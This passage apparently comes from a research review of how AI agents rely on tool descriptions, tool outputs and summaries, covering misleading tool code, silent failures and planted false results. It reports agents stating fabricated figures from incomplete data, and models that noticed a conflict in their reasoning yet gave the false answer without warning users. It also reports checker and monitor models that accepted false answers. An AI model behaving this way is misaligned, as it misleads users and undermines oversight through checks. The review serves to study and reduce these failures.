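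Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the outdated path the agents had found, and no agent corrected the file. Someone who read only the final reply would usually not know that the description was wrong.

The two experiments differ in what happens after the agent follows the file. A missing folder stops the work, while a `print` statement in the wrong style still runs. Mehtiyev and colleagues also describe a study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better practice 100% of the time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard recommended a worse practice. A wrong year in a tool description is an intermediate case, because the archive would openly contradict it but nothing would break if the model ignored the archive.

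### Tools whose descriptions don't match their code

For anything that a tool's result doesn't show, a model has only the tool's description to go on.

The survey of MCP servers by Shi and colleagues measures how often such descriptions are wrong. It counts a tool as inconsistent if

(claimed functions ≠ actual functions) or (the code has a side effect that the description omits)

where a side effect is something like changing a file or sending data elsewhere. Their checker works in three steps:

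1. Software extracts the description and the code behind it, following calls to other functions in the project up to three levels deep.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares them under two opposite prompts, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent.
3. If the two verdicts differ, a third prompt asks the model to settle the matter.

Whether the prompt asked about consistency or inconsistency made a large difference. On 400 human-labelled pairs, the prompt about consistency caught 47.2% of the inconsistent ones. The prompt about inconsistency caught all of them, but only 78.8% of the pairs it flagged were inconsistent. The full procedure caught 97.5%, and 96.0% of the pairs it flagged were inconsistent.

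The 97.5% figure is probably too high for the survey as a whole. The checker had flagged half of the labelled pairs, but only about 11% of all usable pairs. People found 5 inconsistent pairs among the 200 labelled pairs it had not flagged. At that rate, the checker would have missed around 380 inconsistent pairs among the roughly 15,100 it did not flag, and about 13% of all usable pairs would be inconsistent. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five cases.

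Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases. Overclaiming made up 35.4% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8%. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

Shi and colleagues measured only the mismatch between tools' descriptions and their code, without running any agents. They inferred the likely consequences by inspecting individual tools. One tool described as a weather forecast requested exchange rates, which a model would have a good chance of noticing from the result. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. A model would be much less likely to notice this, because the tool still returned the expected text. Here the model relies on the description because it has no alternative, which is different from skipping a source it could have opened.

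In a bug report listed in *AgentRobustBench* (2026), an agent chose the wrong one of two similar tools. One tool's description listed direct flights, but its code handled flights with one stop. This is a single case about tool choice, and it doesn't show what an agent does after the results contradict the description.

### Descriptions weighed against examples

The clearest measurements of discounting come from a simpler setting, where the prompt contains both the description and the evidence. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, showed models a few numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and asked for the next one. A description gave a hint about the average, for example that the average came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30.

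The ideal answer is a weighted average of the description and the examples:

prediction = (c × described mean + n × average of the examples) ÷ (c + n)

Here n is the number of examples, and c is the number of examples that would be as informative as the description, given its stated precision. The examples had a standard deviation of 60, so the hint above has c = 60² ÷ 30² = 4. If the prompt also shows the numbers 548 and 431, which average 489.5, the best guess is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) ÷ 6, or about 503.

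To find out how much use a model actually makes of a description, Nguyen and colleagues compute its effective sample size:

effective sample size = n* − n

where n* is the number of examples the same model needs, without the description, to match the accuracy it reaches with the description and n examples. If a description and 2 examples produce the same average error as 12 examples alone, the description is worth 10 examples.

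The table gives the results for a very precise description (c = 36). In the last two columns, the prompt also includes a statement that the description has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one in ten descriptions is wrong.

| Model | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, with reasoning | 10% wrong, no reasoning | 10% wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
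| Ideal | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Without reasoning, the models gave the precise description too little weight and the examples too much, which is the reverse of discounting. With reasoning, both models weighted the description and the examples almost exactly as they should.

Models' underuse of descriptions partly protected them when a description was wrong and the prompt contained no warning. Six open models, all without reasoning, did worse with such a description than without one. But when they also had four examples, their typical error was between 35 and 64, compared with 124 for a calculation that assumed the description was correct.

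The results with a warning are the best sign that models can check a description against evidence. A calculation that ignored the warning would get no benefit from the description (−0.1), and one that always gave the description 90% of its usual weight would get very little (0.3). To reach 5.0, a model has to rely less on the description when the examples don't fit it.

Whether models use a description in place of its source depends on how the warning is worded. One version of the prompt gave a 50% chance of error and added only that the mean was otherwise "unknown". With that wording, 89% of GPT-6 Sol's replies were close to the answer it would get by halving the description's weight regardless of what the examples showed. When the prompt also included the range the mean would otherwise come from, the share of replies close to the ideal answer rose from 10% to 90% for GPT-6 Sol and from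 15% to 98% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The phrasing of the description also mattered. In replies where Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned, it repeated the described mean 91% of the time when the description took the form "Mean: 510 ± 30", and 71% of the time when it took the form "about 510, give or take 30". This repetition is the closest the study comes to showing discounting, because the examples were in the prompt. However, a reader could take "Mean: 510" as a statement of the answer, in which case repeating it would be sensible.

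A smaller experiment used descriptions in words. The models sorted messages into two folders using some sorted examples and a note describing the filing policy. The note had a 50% chance of being wrong. The experiment compared the models' predictions with those of an ideal method and those of a method that didn't adjust its trust in the note, counting only cases where the two methods clearly differed. With four examples and reasoning, 99% of Haiku's predictions and 87% of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to the ideal method's. For GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, the share was 45%.

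Training may also affect how much a model relies on descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a related task, then tested them with descriptions, 10% of which were irrelevant. When given six or more examples, networks trained only on relevant descriptions did worse with a description than without one. Networks trained with 1% irrelevant descriptions still benefited from having a description. If language models are similar, a model trained only on accurate tool descriptions might keep relying on a false description despite evidence against it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

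These experiments don't test whether models skip a source, because there is no source to open, but the theory behind them is still relevant. In one version of the problem, a very precise description that is always right is worth about 106 examples to a reader who has seen none. If one description in ten is about the wrong task, its value falls to 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. A detailed description is therefore a poor replacement for a source if there is real doubt about whether it is correct.

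The comparison with an archive has limits. The examples are noisy, so the best answer is usually a compromise between them and the description. In the planetarium example, a single record is enough to answer the question, and a compromise between 1989 and 1994 would make no sense.

### Comments that contradict a program

A model that reads a program with comments has both the source, which is the code, and a description of it. *CodeCrash* (2025) tests models on programs whose comments are misleading. In one case, a short function collects the items from its inputs and returns them, but its comments state that it always returns an empty result. GPT-4o worked through the code step by step and reached the correct output, but then gave the answer the comments implied instead.

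This is a very clear case of discounting, because the model had already derived the right answer from the source. The comments did not appear in its written reasoning, so a user reading it would have had no warning. *CodeCrash* concludes that language models treat comments as authoritative. One example is weak support for a general claim, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the case shows that a model can open and understand a source and still not rely on it.

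### Notes and snippets in place of web pages

Deep-research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. Much of what the report-writing model reads is another model's description of a page. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where errors enter three such systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, search software returns snippets and summaries, researcher agents turn these into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report.

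Snippets copied from a page can lose the context that made them true, but this was rare. The table shows the share of sampled items that had a mistake in the two systems whose snippets Hirsch and colleagues could check.

| Text | AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Summaries by the search software | 62.0% | 0.9% |
| Notes by the researcher agents | 70.8% | 46.6% |

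They traced none of the errors in the final reports to snippets. AI-Q's summaries combine several pages while MS-Agent's cover one page each, which may explain the large gap between them. Mistakes include missing citations as well as false statements, although 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's notes were claims that the researcher's input didn't fully support. A much weaker model wrote the notes than wrote the final report, so note-writing itself may not be the cause. A language model made these judgments, and it agreed with people on 76% of 50 sentences.

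AI-Q normally gives the orchestrator each note with the raw snippets attached. In a separate test on 50 questions, Hirsch and colleagues removed the notes and left only the snippets. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the overall quality of the reports hardly changed. Because the orchestrator had the snippets in both cases, it may have been relying on the notes over better evidence, which would be a mild form of discounting. But the standard errors are about 4 points, and an instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by the same amount with the notes still in place, so the gain could come from easier citing. The orchestrator also couldn't open the web pages, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would skip them if it had the choice.

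In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), the agent does have that choice. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running a program that simulates the chemistry of water, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. They received either the full report or a table of contents from which they could choose lines to read. They computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but gave it as their answer less often with the table of contents. Showing agents a description first, and the source only on request, can evidently lower accuracy even when the description is accurate. A table of contents holds no values, though, so these agents could not have copied a wrong answer from it. Adding a value to each entry, and making some of the values wrong, would make this experiment very similar to the planetarium test.

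## What happens when a tool's output misdescribes its own search?

An AI research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York searches a historical archive of 17,807 documents. A search for the year 1920 matches 4,772 documents, but the assistant's search tool fetched only 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The model could not see the database or the tool's code, so it had no sign that 4,752 documents were missing.

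Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, traces this error to the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text a model reads. The search had worked. Unlike a tool description, a formatter's wording arrives with the results, and a model has good reason to treat it as evidence.

### Four defects in one archive

Jeffries found four kinds of misleading output in the system:

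- **Overstated scope.** A search within a document read at most the first 1,000,000 characters of each field, but when it found nothing, the output still included "Searched the FULL text". In one transcript, a search term first appeared at character 1,000,072.
- **Hidden result limits.** The output gave the number of documents fetched as the number found. Besides 1920, another 89 years had more matches than the tool could return at once.
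- **Estimates shown as facts.** The tool guessed a page number from how far through the text a match occurred, then gave the guess as the page. A code review caught this one before release, and Jeffries recreated it for the experiment.
- **Identifiers with no stated numbering system.** Documents and page scans had separate numbers, but the output didn't indicate which was which. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. The assistant once cited a document number as a scan, which produced a working reference to the wrong item.

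### One result, two wordings

To measure the effect of these defects, Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each kind. Each case is a single tool call with a known correct answer, and its result has a faulty version and a clear one. For 1920, the clear version began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and added that the other 4,752 were not listed. The question and system prompt were the same for both versions. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

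Before the main run, Jeffries listed the claims that an answer to each case could and could not make. An answer passed if it hedged a doubtful claim. Two models graded every answer and agreed on 96% of them, and a person settled the rest. Eight cases had been used to refine the grading instructions, so the results below cover the other 32, with 120 answers in each cell.

| Defect | Unsupported claims, faulty wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording |
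|---|---|---|
| Overstated scope | 100% | 8% |
| Hidden result limit | 62% | 0% |
| Estimate shown as fact | 100% | 20% |
| Unlabelled identifier | 100% | 94% |

The rate for hidden limits starts lower because the rules counted only claims about the whole archive as errors and allowed answers such as "the search returned 20". Part of the remaining 20% for estimates came from models presenting a second number as certain. The clear wording marked "page 8 of 14" as an estimate, but the same line also gave a page number within the wider archive, based on the same guess.

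Identifiers barely improved because the user asked for a scan number and the output contained only a document number and a link. Under the clear wording, only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that no scan number was present. Most of the others gave the document number as a scan number, and some gave part of the link.

Jeffries concludes that software needs to enforce identifiers, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs. That seems sensible, but the clear wording was also much weaker for this defect than for the others. In Jeffries's example, it changes "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]" without explanation. A sentence stating that the output contained no scan numbers might have worked better.

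### Models that check answers against the output

Some developers have a second model check an answer against the tool output before a user sees it. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case, for example that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool output supported every claim in the answer. In the cases about scope, result limits and estimates, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 checks with the faulty wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clear wording. In the identifier cases, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 checks to 14.

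The checking models were mostly doing what Jeffries had asked. An output that contains "Searched the FULL text" does support an answer that the term is absent. The checking models also accepted 92% to 95% of the unsupported answers that the agents themselves had written about these three defects.

Jeffries ran a control experiment to test what a checking model needs to catch such errors. It used 46 false answers that agents had written about scope or result limits, and varied the question and the evidence. The table shows how often the checking models accepted the answers.

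| Question to the checking model | Tool output only | Tool output plus the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Acceptance fell to zero only when the models had the missing facts and a question that made those facts relevant. Asking whether the answer is correct doesn't help if nothing in the evidence contradicts it. Adding the missing facts helps only partly if the question is whether the evidence supports the answer, because the tool output still supports it and a checking model can reasonably ignore everything else.

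All 46 answers were false, so the control doesn't show whether the same models would have accepted true ones. Also, only someone who can see the database or the code can supply the missing facts, and that person could fix the formatter instead.

Other kinds of checking have the same weakness. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents file and database tasks and made some tool calls fail. When a call returned a plausible but degraded result, such as half the rows in a table, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half of a company's sales and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A monitoring system that combined a stronger model with checks in code reduced the rate only to 32.1%. It usually did nothing, because it started work only after an error message and because a correct sum of incomplete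 rows is still consistent with those rows.

General instructions don't supply the missing information either. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to say when data was unavailable and never invent a value. This reduced false answers after explicit errors but not after degraded results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. Adding a prompt line that asked them to check each result made no difference.

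### Stating a limit without an instruction

Jeffries's clear wordings often combine a fact with an instruction, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the fact alone. This is especially hard to judge in the scope example, where the faulty version allowed the model to tell the user that the term was absent from the transcript and the clear version forbade it. Part of the drop from 100% to 8% may therefore come from reversing the instruction.

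Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure without an instruction in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They used 16 tasks in which, for example, a user asks an agent to cancel a named person's flight reservation and two reservations match the name. The agent should look further or ask which one the user means. The researchers changed only what the search returned and recorded how often agents went ahead. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

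| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with a limit stated in the tool description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

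A plain statement of fact was enough to stop the newest models, and it worked better in the result than in the tool description. The earlier agents mostly ignored the note, although most of them could say, when asked separately, that more records might exist. Jeffries also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the search returned a count, it differed from the other earlier agents by looking up the second record every time and almost never acting on the first.

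However, with the note, the newest models also went ahead less than 15% of the time when there was only one match, since the note left open whether others existed. An exact count is more useful than a general warning, at least when the tool can provide one, because it lets a model act when there is one match and stop when there are more.

### Warnings that leave nothing else to report

Even a well-founded warning can fail if the model has no other answer to give. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked seven open models how many records in a catalogue met several conditions. The catalogue's software had faults, such as ignoring one of the conditions, and returned a wrong count without an error message. The models reported a wrong count 74.0% of the time.

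The researchers detected these faults by sending extra queries to the same catalogue. For any conditions A and B, a working search must satisfy

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose 120 records date from 1920 and 30 of them are letters. The two counts on the left should be 30 and 90. If the software ignores the condition about letters, it returns 120 for both, and the sum is 240 instead of 120.

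| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model received a warning | 70.1% |
| The model received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withheld the count | 1.7% |

The warning by itself had almost no effect. When models were also allowed to decline, their error rates ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. Permission to decline had no effect without the check, so the models needed both the evidence and an acceptable alternative to giving a number. Withholding the count was the most reliable method, but it mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer.

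In Jeffries's experiment, the clear output for 1920 included the true total, so the model could report 4,772. The warning in the experiment by Dip and colleagues showed that the count was unreliable but didn't give a better one. This difference may explain why clear wording had a much larger effect in Jeffries's experiment.

A judging model in the same study produced a pattern similar to Jeffries's control. Even when the software blocked every result the judge rejected, 70.8% of answers were wrong if the judge hadn't seen the extra queries, compared with 6.1% if it had. When the judge's verdict was only advice to the agent, seeing them made no real difference.

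### Agents that can search again

Jeffries gave each agent one tool result and one chance to answer, and left out the working system's prompt, which warns about some of these defects. A deployed agent might notice a gap and search again.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found that an agent can make up for shortened tool results by making more tool calls. Their agent diagnosed computer faults from activity logs, and the software around it cut off long tool results before the model read them. In a controlled test where the agent could find the evidence in more than one way, it named the right process in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them, but the cuts raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. On a larger log where there was apparently no such alternative, the agent succeeded in 0 of 5 runs with the cuts and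 3 of 6 without them, too few runs to be conclusive.

Agents don't always look for results that a tool left out. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined the logs of one program that connects coding agents to outside services and found no case of an agent asking for the next part of a shortened result. In *WorkBench Revisited*, a test of office tasks, Styles and Miller (2026) report that leading models still occasionally treat five search results as complete, although the tool's description says it returns at most five. The tasks are easy and this failure is now rare, since the best model completed 98% of them.

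### How common these defects are

Jeffries chose cases that would trigger known defects in a single system, so the rates don't indicate how often such errors occur in practice. He was the study's only author and had worked on the system he was testing. Surveys by other researchers suggest that the problem is widespread.

Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 418 search and lookup tools. Among the general-purpose tools that limit their results, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed, though nearly all of them returned at least ten. Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research services for more records than they allow at once, and 6 returned fewer than requested without an error. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools, most often involving incomplete information.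 They had looked for tools with suspected problems, so this isn't a failure rate.

An empty result can mislead as badly as a shortened one. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error in either case. Agents noticed such silent failures in 12% of cases and never repaired the search. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no such records existed. For one such setting, models chose an unrecognised value in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 after the researchers listed the permitted values in the tool's schema.

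Defects in a formatter may be fairly easy to find, because they are visible in the code. Jeffries wrote a short prompt that asks a coding agent to compare each tool's output text with what its code does. Codex and Claude Code both found the two defects still present in an old version of the archive system, and together they reported twelve more. This is a weak test, because Jeffries already knew what to look for. But the prompt also turned up problems in two well-known open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In OpenClaw, a tool reported messages as not found when they were older than the period it had searched, and the project has accepted Jeffries's fix.

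## Does a model trust a claim more because a tool returned it?

Language models often repeat a tool's false result even when they could have given the right answer on their own. It is harder to show that they do so because the result came from a tool. In arithmetic, models accept a wrong number more readily from a tool than from a user, but with search results and document summaries, how the content arrives seems to make much less difference.

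### False results from three kinds of tool

Yang and colleagues ran two other experiments on the 14 models from their web-search test. In one, the model asked a sub-agent, a second language model working on its behalf, to summarise documents. The model received five-sentence summaries in which one main claim was false. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the network as using convolution instead of attention. In the other experiment, the model wrote and ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters made every number in the output too large or too small by up to a factor of two, and in half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

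| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The results for code are the most surprising, because the models needed the least help there. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems by itself, yet it gave the tool's false number on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Muse Glimmer 30B did so on only 4.7% of the problems it could solve. Most models seem to have checked the output roughly, since they adopted 56.3% of the false numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

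The adoption rate for summaries looks low partly because a model that writes its own short summary can leave out any claim, true or false. For six of the models, the final summaries included the true claim 68.1% of the time when the sub-agent's report was correct, and the false claim 39.0% of the time when the report was false. These models passed on false claims more than half as often as true ones.

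Yang and colleagues also ran the search task on four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The test had only 90 questions, so the differences among the models mean little, but all four clearly gave up some correct answers.

The highest rate in the study, 94.7%, comes from multiple-choice questions about long documents. Seven models, which couldn't read the documents themselves, received a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences, in which the experimenters had changed one decisive sentence to support a wrong option. The models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly with accurate reports and 40.3% with no report, so it made sense to follow the report. The override rate of 91.9% is also less alarming than it looks, because random guessing among four options would make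 a question count as known about 16% of the time. Still, an agent that delegates its reading evidently has almost no defence against one false sentence in the report.

### One false answer, delivered three ways

Yang and colleagues tested whether delivery matters by giving six models false content as a tool result, in the user's message, or as retrieved context under the heading "Context:". In the search task, the user's message introduced the passages with "Here's what I found online:". The table shows how often the models adopted the false content.

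| Content | Tool result | User's message | Retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

How the text was delivered made no reliable difference for summaries. Models adopted false search results about as often from a user as from a tool, and somewhat more often when the results appeared under the context heading. These averages combine opposite effects in individual models. On matched questions, Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate was 17 points higher when the results came from the user than when they came from the tool, while GPT-OSS-20B's was 7 points lower.

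The code result is weaker evidence that models defer to tools than it looks, because the conditions differed in more than the source. In the tool version, the model wrote the program itself, and the system prompt included the instruction "Use the tool to solve the problem." In the user's version, the message just stated a number. If that version used the study's standard prompt for working without tools, as the search task did, the prompt also included "Solve the problem yourself," and a model that obeyed would have had little reason to use the number. The search conditions also differed, since the model with the tool chose its own search words and could search again, while the other two versions supplied one fixed set of five results.

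Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems with the same wrong value presented either as a tool's output or as a sentence from the user. All nine adopted the value more often when it came from the tool, and the tool's name made little difference. When the value came from the user, every model adopted it more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 points. Part of a tool's influence therefore seems to come from the claim that something computed the answer, and a user can make the same claim by mentioning a calculator.

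Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a shown value with an equation that, in simplified form, is

log(odds after) = w × log(odds before) + boost

The odds compare the shown value with the true one, w is the weight the model's earlier preference keeps, and the boost is the support the evidence adds. For an ideal reasoner, w would be 1. For Llama 3.1 70B, w was 0.65 when the value came from a user and 0.35 when it came from a tool. If the model at first favours the true answer by 100 to 1, that preference shrinks, before any boost, to about 20 to 1 with the user's sentence and 5 to 1 with the tool's output. In all nine models, w was lower for tools than for users. A tool result apparently adds support for its value and also makes the model discount its earlier preference.

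### Choosing a fair comparison

An agent may save an unchecked guess to its memory and read it back days later as a tool result with a record number. Bronder tested whether this format makes a claim more persuasive. In each trial, Claude Opus 5 was asked for the colour code assigned to an item with a meaningless name, and had to answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. The conversation contained a false code for the item and no evidence against it.

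In the first study, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier remark by the assistant. In a second study, which Bronder preregistered, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. By themselves, these results suggest that the model trusts a tool result more than plain text.

But the assistant's remark was a poor comparison for the tool result. The model also abstained every time when the conversation contained no claim about the item, so the remark had no visible effect. And the user had asked the model to retrieve a particular record, a request that only the tool result answered.

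In a third study, Bronder made a better comparison. The user told the model to expect two records, one from the tool and one in plain text, and to inspect both. Only one record concerned the item in question. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the relevant record came from the tool, and in 60 of 60 when it was in plain text.

Both rates are so close to the maximum that the study can't show whether the two formats are equally persuasive. It does show that a false claim can be persuasive without coming from a tool if the task presents it as a record to use. The earlier gap may have come from comparing a record the user had requested with an unrequested remark. Nothing in the conversation contradicted the records, so giving the code may have been the reasonable way to complete the task.

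The tool's description in the first two studies included the warning that the returned content "is not verification". The model adopted false codes anyway, but Bronder didn't test the tool without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown.

### Asking the model to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models, adding one at a time to the system prompt:

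- **Compare:** compare the tool's result with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task, and base the answer on that comparison.
- **Verify:** if the result conflicts with these, make one substantially different check that looks for independent counterevidence.
- **Disclose:** if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user the competing claims and explain which one the answer uses.

The table shows the adoption rate with false results, followed in parentheses by accuracy with correct ones.

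| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The Compare and Verify prompts both led models to adopt fewer false results from all three tools, though models still adopted more than two thirds of those from search and roughly a third of those from the other two tools. Yang and colleagues prefer Verify because it didn't lower accuracy. Accuracy may have held up because their prompt, unlike FutureBench's Verify prompt, has no rule that gives the retrieved text priority.

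The drop in search accuracy under Compare comes almost entirely from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models barely changed on average. In the trials with false results, Qwen encountered the planted answer on only 49% of the questions under Compare, compared with 90% without the instruction. Compare is an instruction about how to use results, but it probably also made Qwen search less often and answer from memory, which was right on only 42.3% of the questions.

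This also complicates the adoption rates, which cover only trials where the planted answer reached the model. On the questions that both conditions share, GPT-5.4 mini's adoption in search fell by only 3.1 points under Compare. Its overall rate fell further, from 72.0% to 56.1%, largely because Compare brought the planted answer into 85 questions where it hadn't appeared before, and the model adopted it on 13 of them.

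The effects varied widely between models. The Verify instruction cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false code output by 29 points but didn't reduce its adoption of false search results. Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to any of the instructions with any tool.

Verify had little chance to work because the experiment contained no independent evidence. If the model searched again with different words, the experimenters rewrote the new results to support the same planted answer. A second program returned numbers with the same distortion as the first, and a second request to the sub-agent returned the same summary. Only the model's own knowledge or arithmetic could expose the error. The experiment may therefore understate how much further calls could help if a second source were accurate. It also shows why more tool calls aren't evidence of better checking. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) makes the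 same point about data agents, which may consult the same unreliable source again.

Bronder's results were much better in a separate run where Claude Opus 5 had a reliable second source, a tool that always returned the correct code. The model called the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code. The prompt invited it to check and checking carried no penalty, so these conditions were close to the best possible.

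Yang and colleagues also tried further training, with little success. Only one method reduced adoption of false search results in all three models they trained, by 1.1 to 4.7 points. It teaches a model to prefer answers that resist the planted claim.

### Labels on search results

A search provider could instead label each result and let the model decide how much weight to give it. Yang and colleagues added reliability labels ("High", "Low", 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95) or source labels (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) to false search results. They also told the model to consider the label when choosing its answer.

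| Label | Adoption rate, average of six models |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |

Comparing "High" with "Low" isolates the effect of the label, because nothing else differs between them. On matched questions, models adopted the planted answer 4.4 points more often under "High", and all six models had a higher rate under "High". Adoption was also about 5 points lower under "Low" than with no label, but that difference may not be due to the label alone. The prompt for the labelled runs also contained the added instruction, which could make a model more careful whatever the label said. Those runs also drew on stored search results, while the unlabelled ones could send new searches.

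GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate was 81.4% without labels and between 67% and 75% with each label, including "High". When the experimenters kept the labels but removed the instruction, the rate was about 78% under "Low" and 80% under "High", so the instruction evidently had more effect than the label for this model. Across all six models, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect without the instruction.

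The source labels had small effects. Models adopted slightly fewer claims from results labeled "Reddit" than from results labeled "Reuters", but the difference was too small to mean much. The results kept their original web domains, so a label such as "Reuters" could contradict the address next to it.

Yang and colleagues tested labels only on false results, so they did not measure how much correct information a "Low" label would cause models to reject. Bronder's first study suggests that a warning could have this effect. One condition wrapped the tool's record in ten extra fields, including one that marked it "unchecked". The model still gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as without the wrapper, but it used a correct record in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 without it. Because the wrapper added all ten fields at once, the word "unchecked" may not have caused the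 change.

### Conflicts that the user never sees

Models often write in their reasoning that something is wrong but still give the false answer. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in trials where the model had adopted a plausible planted answer. The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned a conflict and how often it contained the correct value.

| Model | Code: conflict | Code: correct value | Search: conflict | Search: correct value |
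|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 87.9% | 73.0% | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 96.0% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 5.8% |

Qwen3-30B gave the false number in 355 trials. In 259 of them, it had first written the correct number in its reasoning, and it never warned the user in those trials. The GPT models' rates of writing the correct number first may be lower because OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the false answers in the search and code tasks came with a warning. Muse Glimmer included a warning in about half of its false search answers, and the rate for the other models was 1.5%.

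These figures cover only trials that ended in a false answer, so noticing a conflict may have kept models from adopting the false answer in other trials. "Conflict" also includes complaints about rounding or formatting. In the code task, a model might have given the tool's number because the prompt told it to use the tool, but that wouldn't explain the missing warnings, since the prompt didn't forbid them.

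Kawada and Kellis found the same separation between checking and answering. They gave 12 open models logic problems that required setting several variables to true or false so that every condition held. In one trial the model judged whether a proposed solution was valid, and in another it solved the problem with that proposal in its input. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

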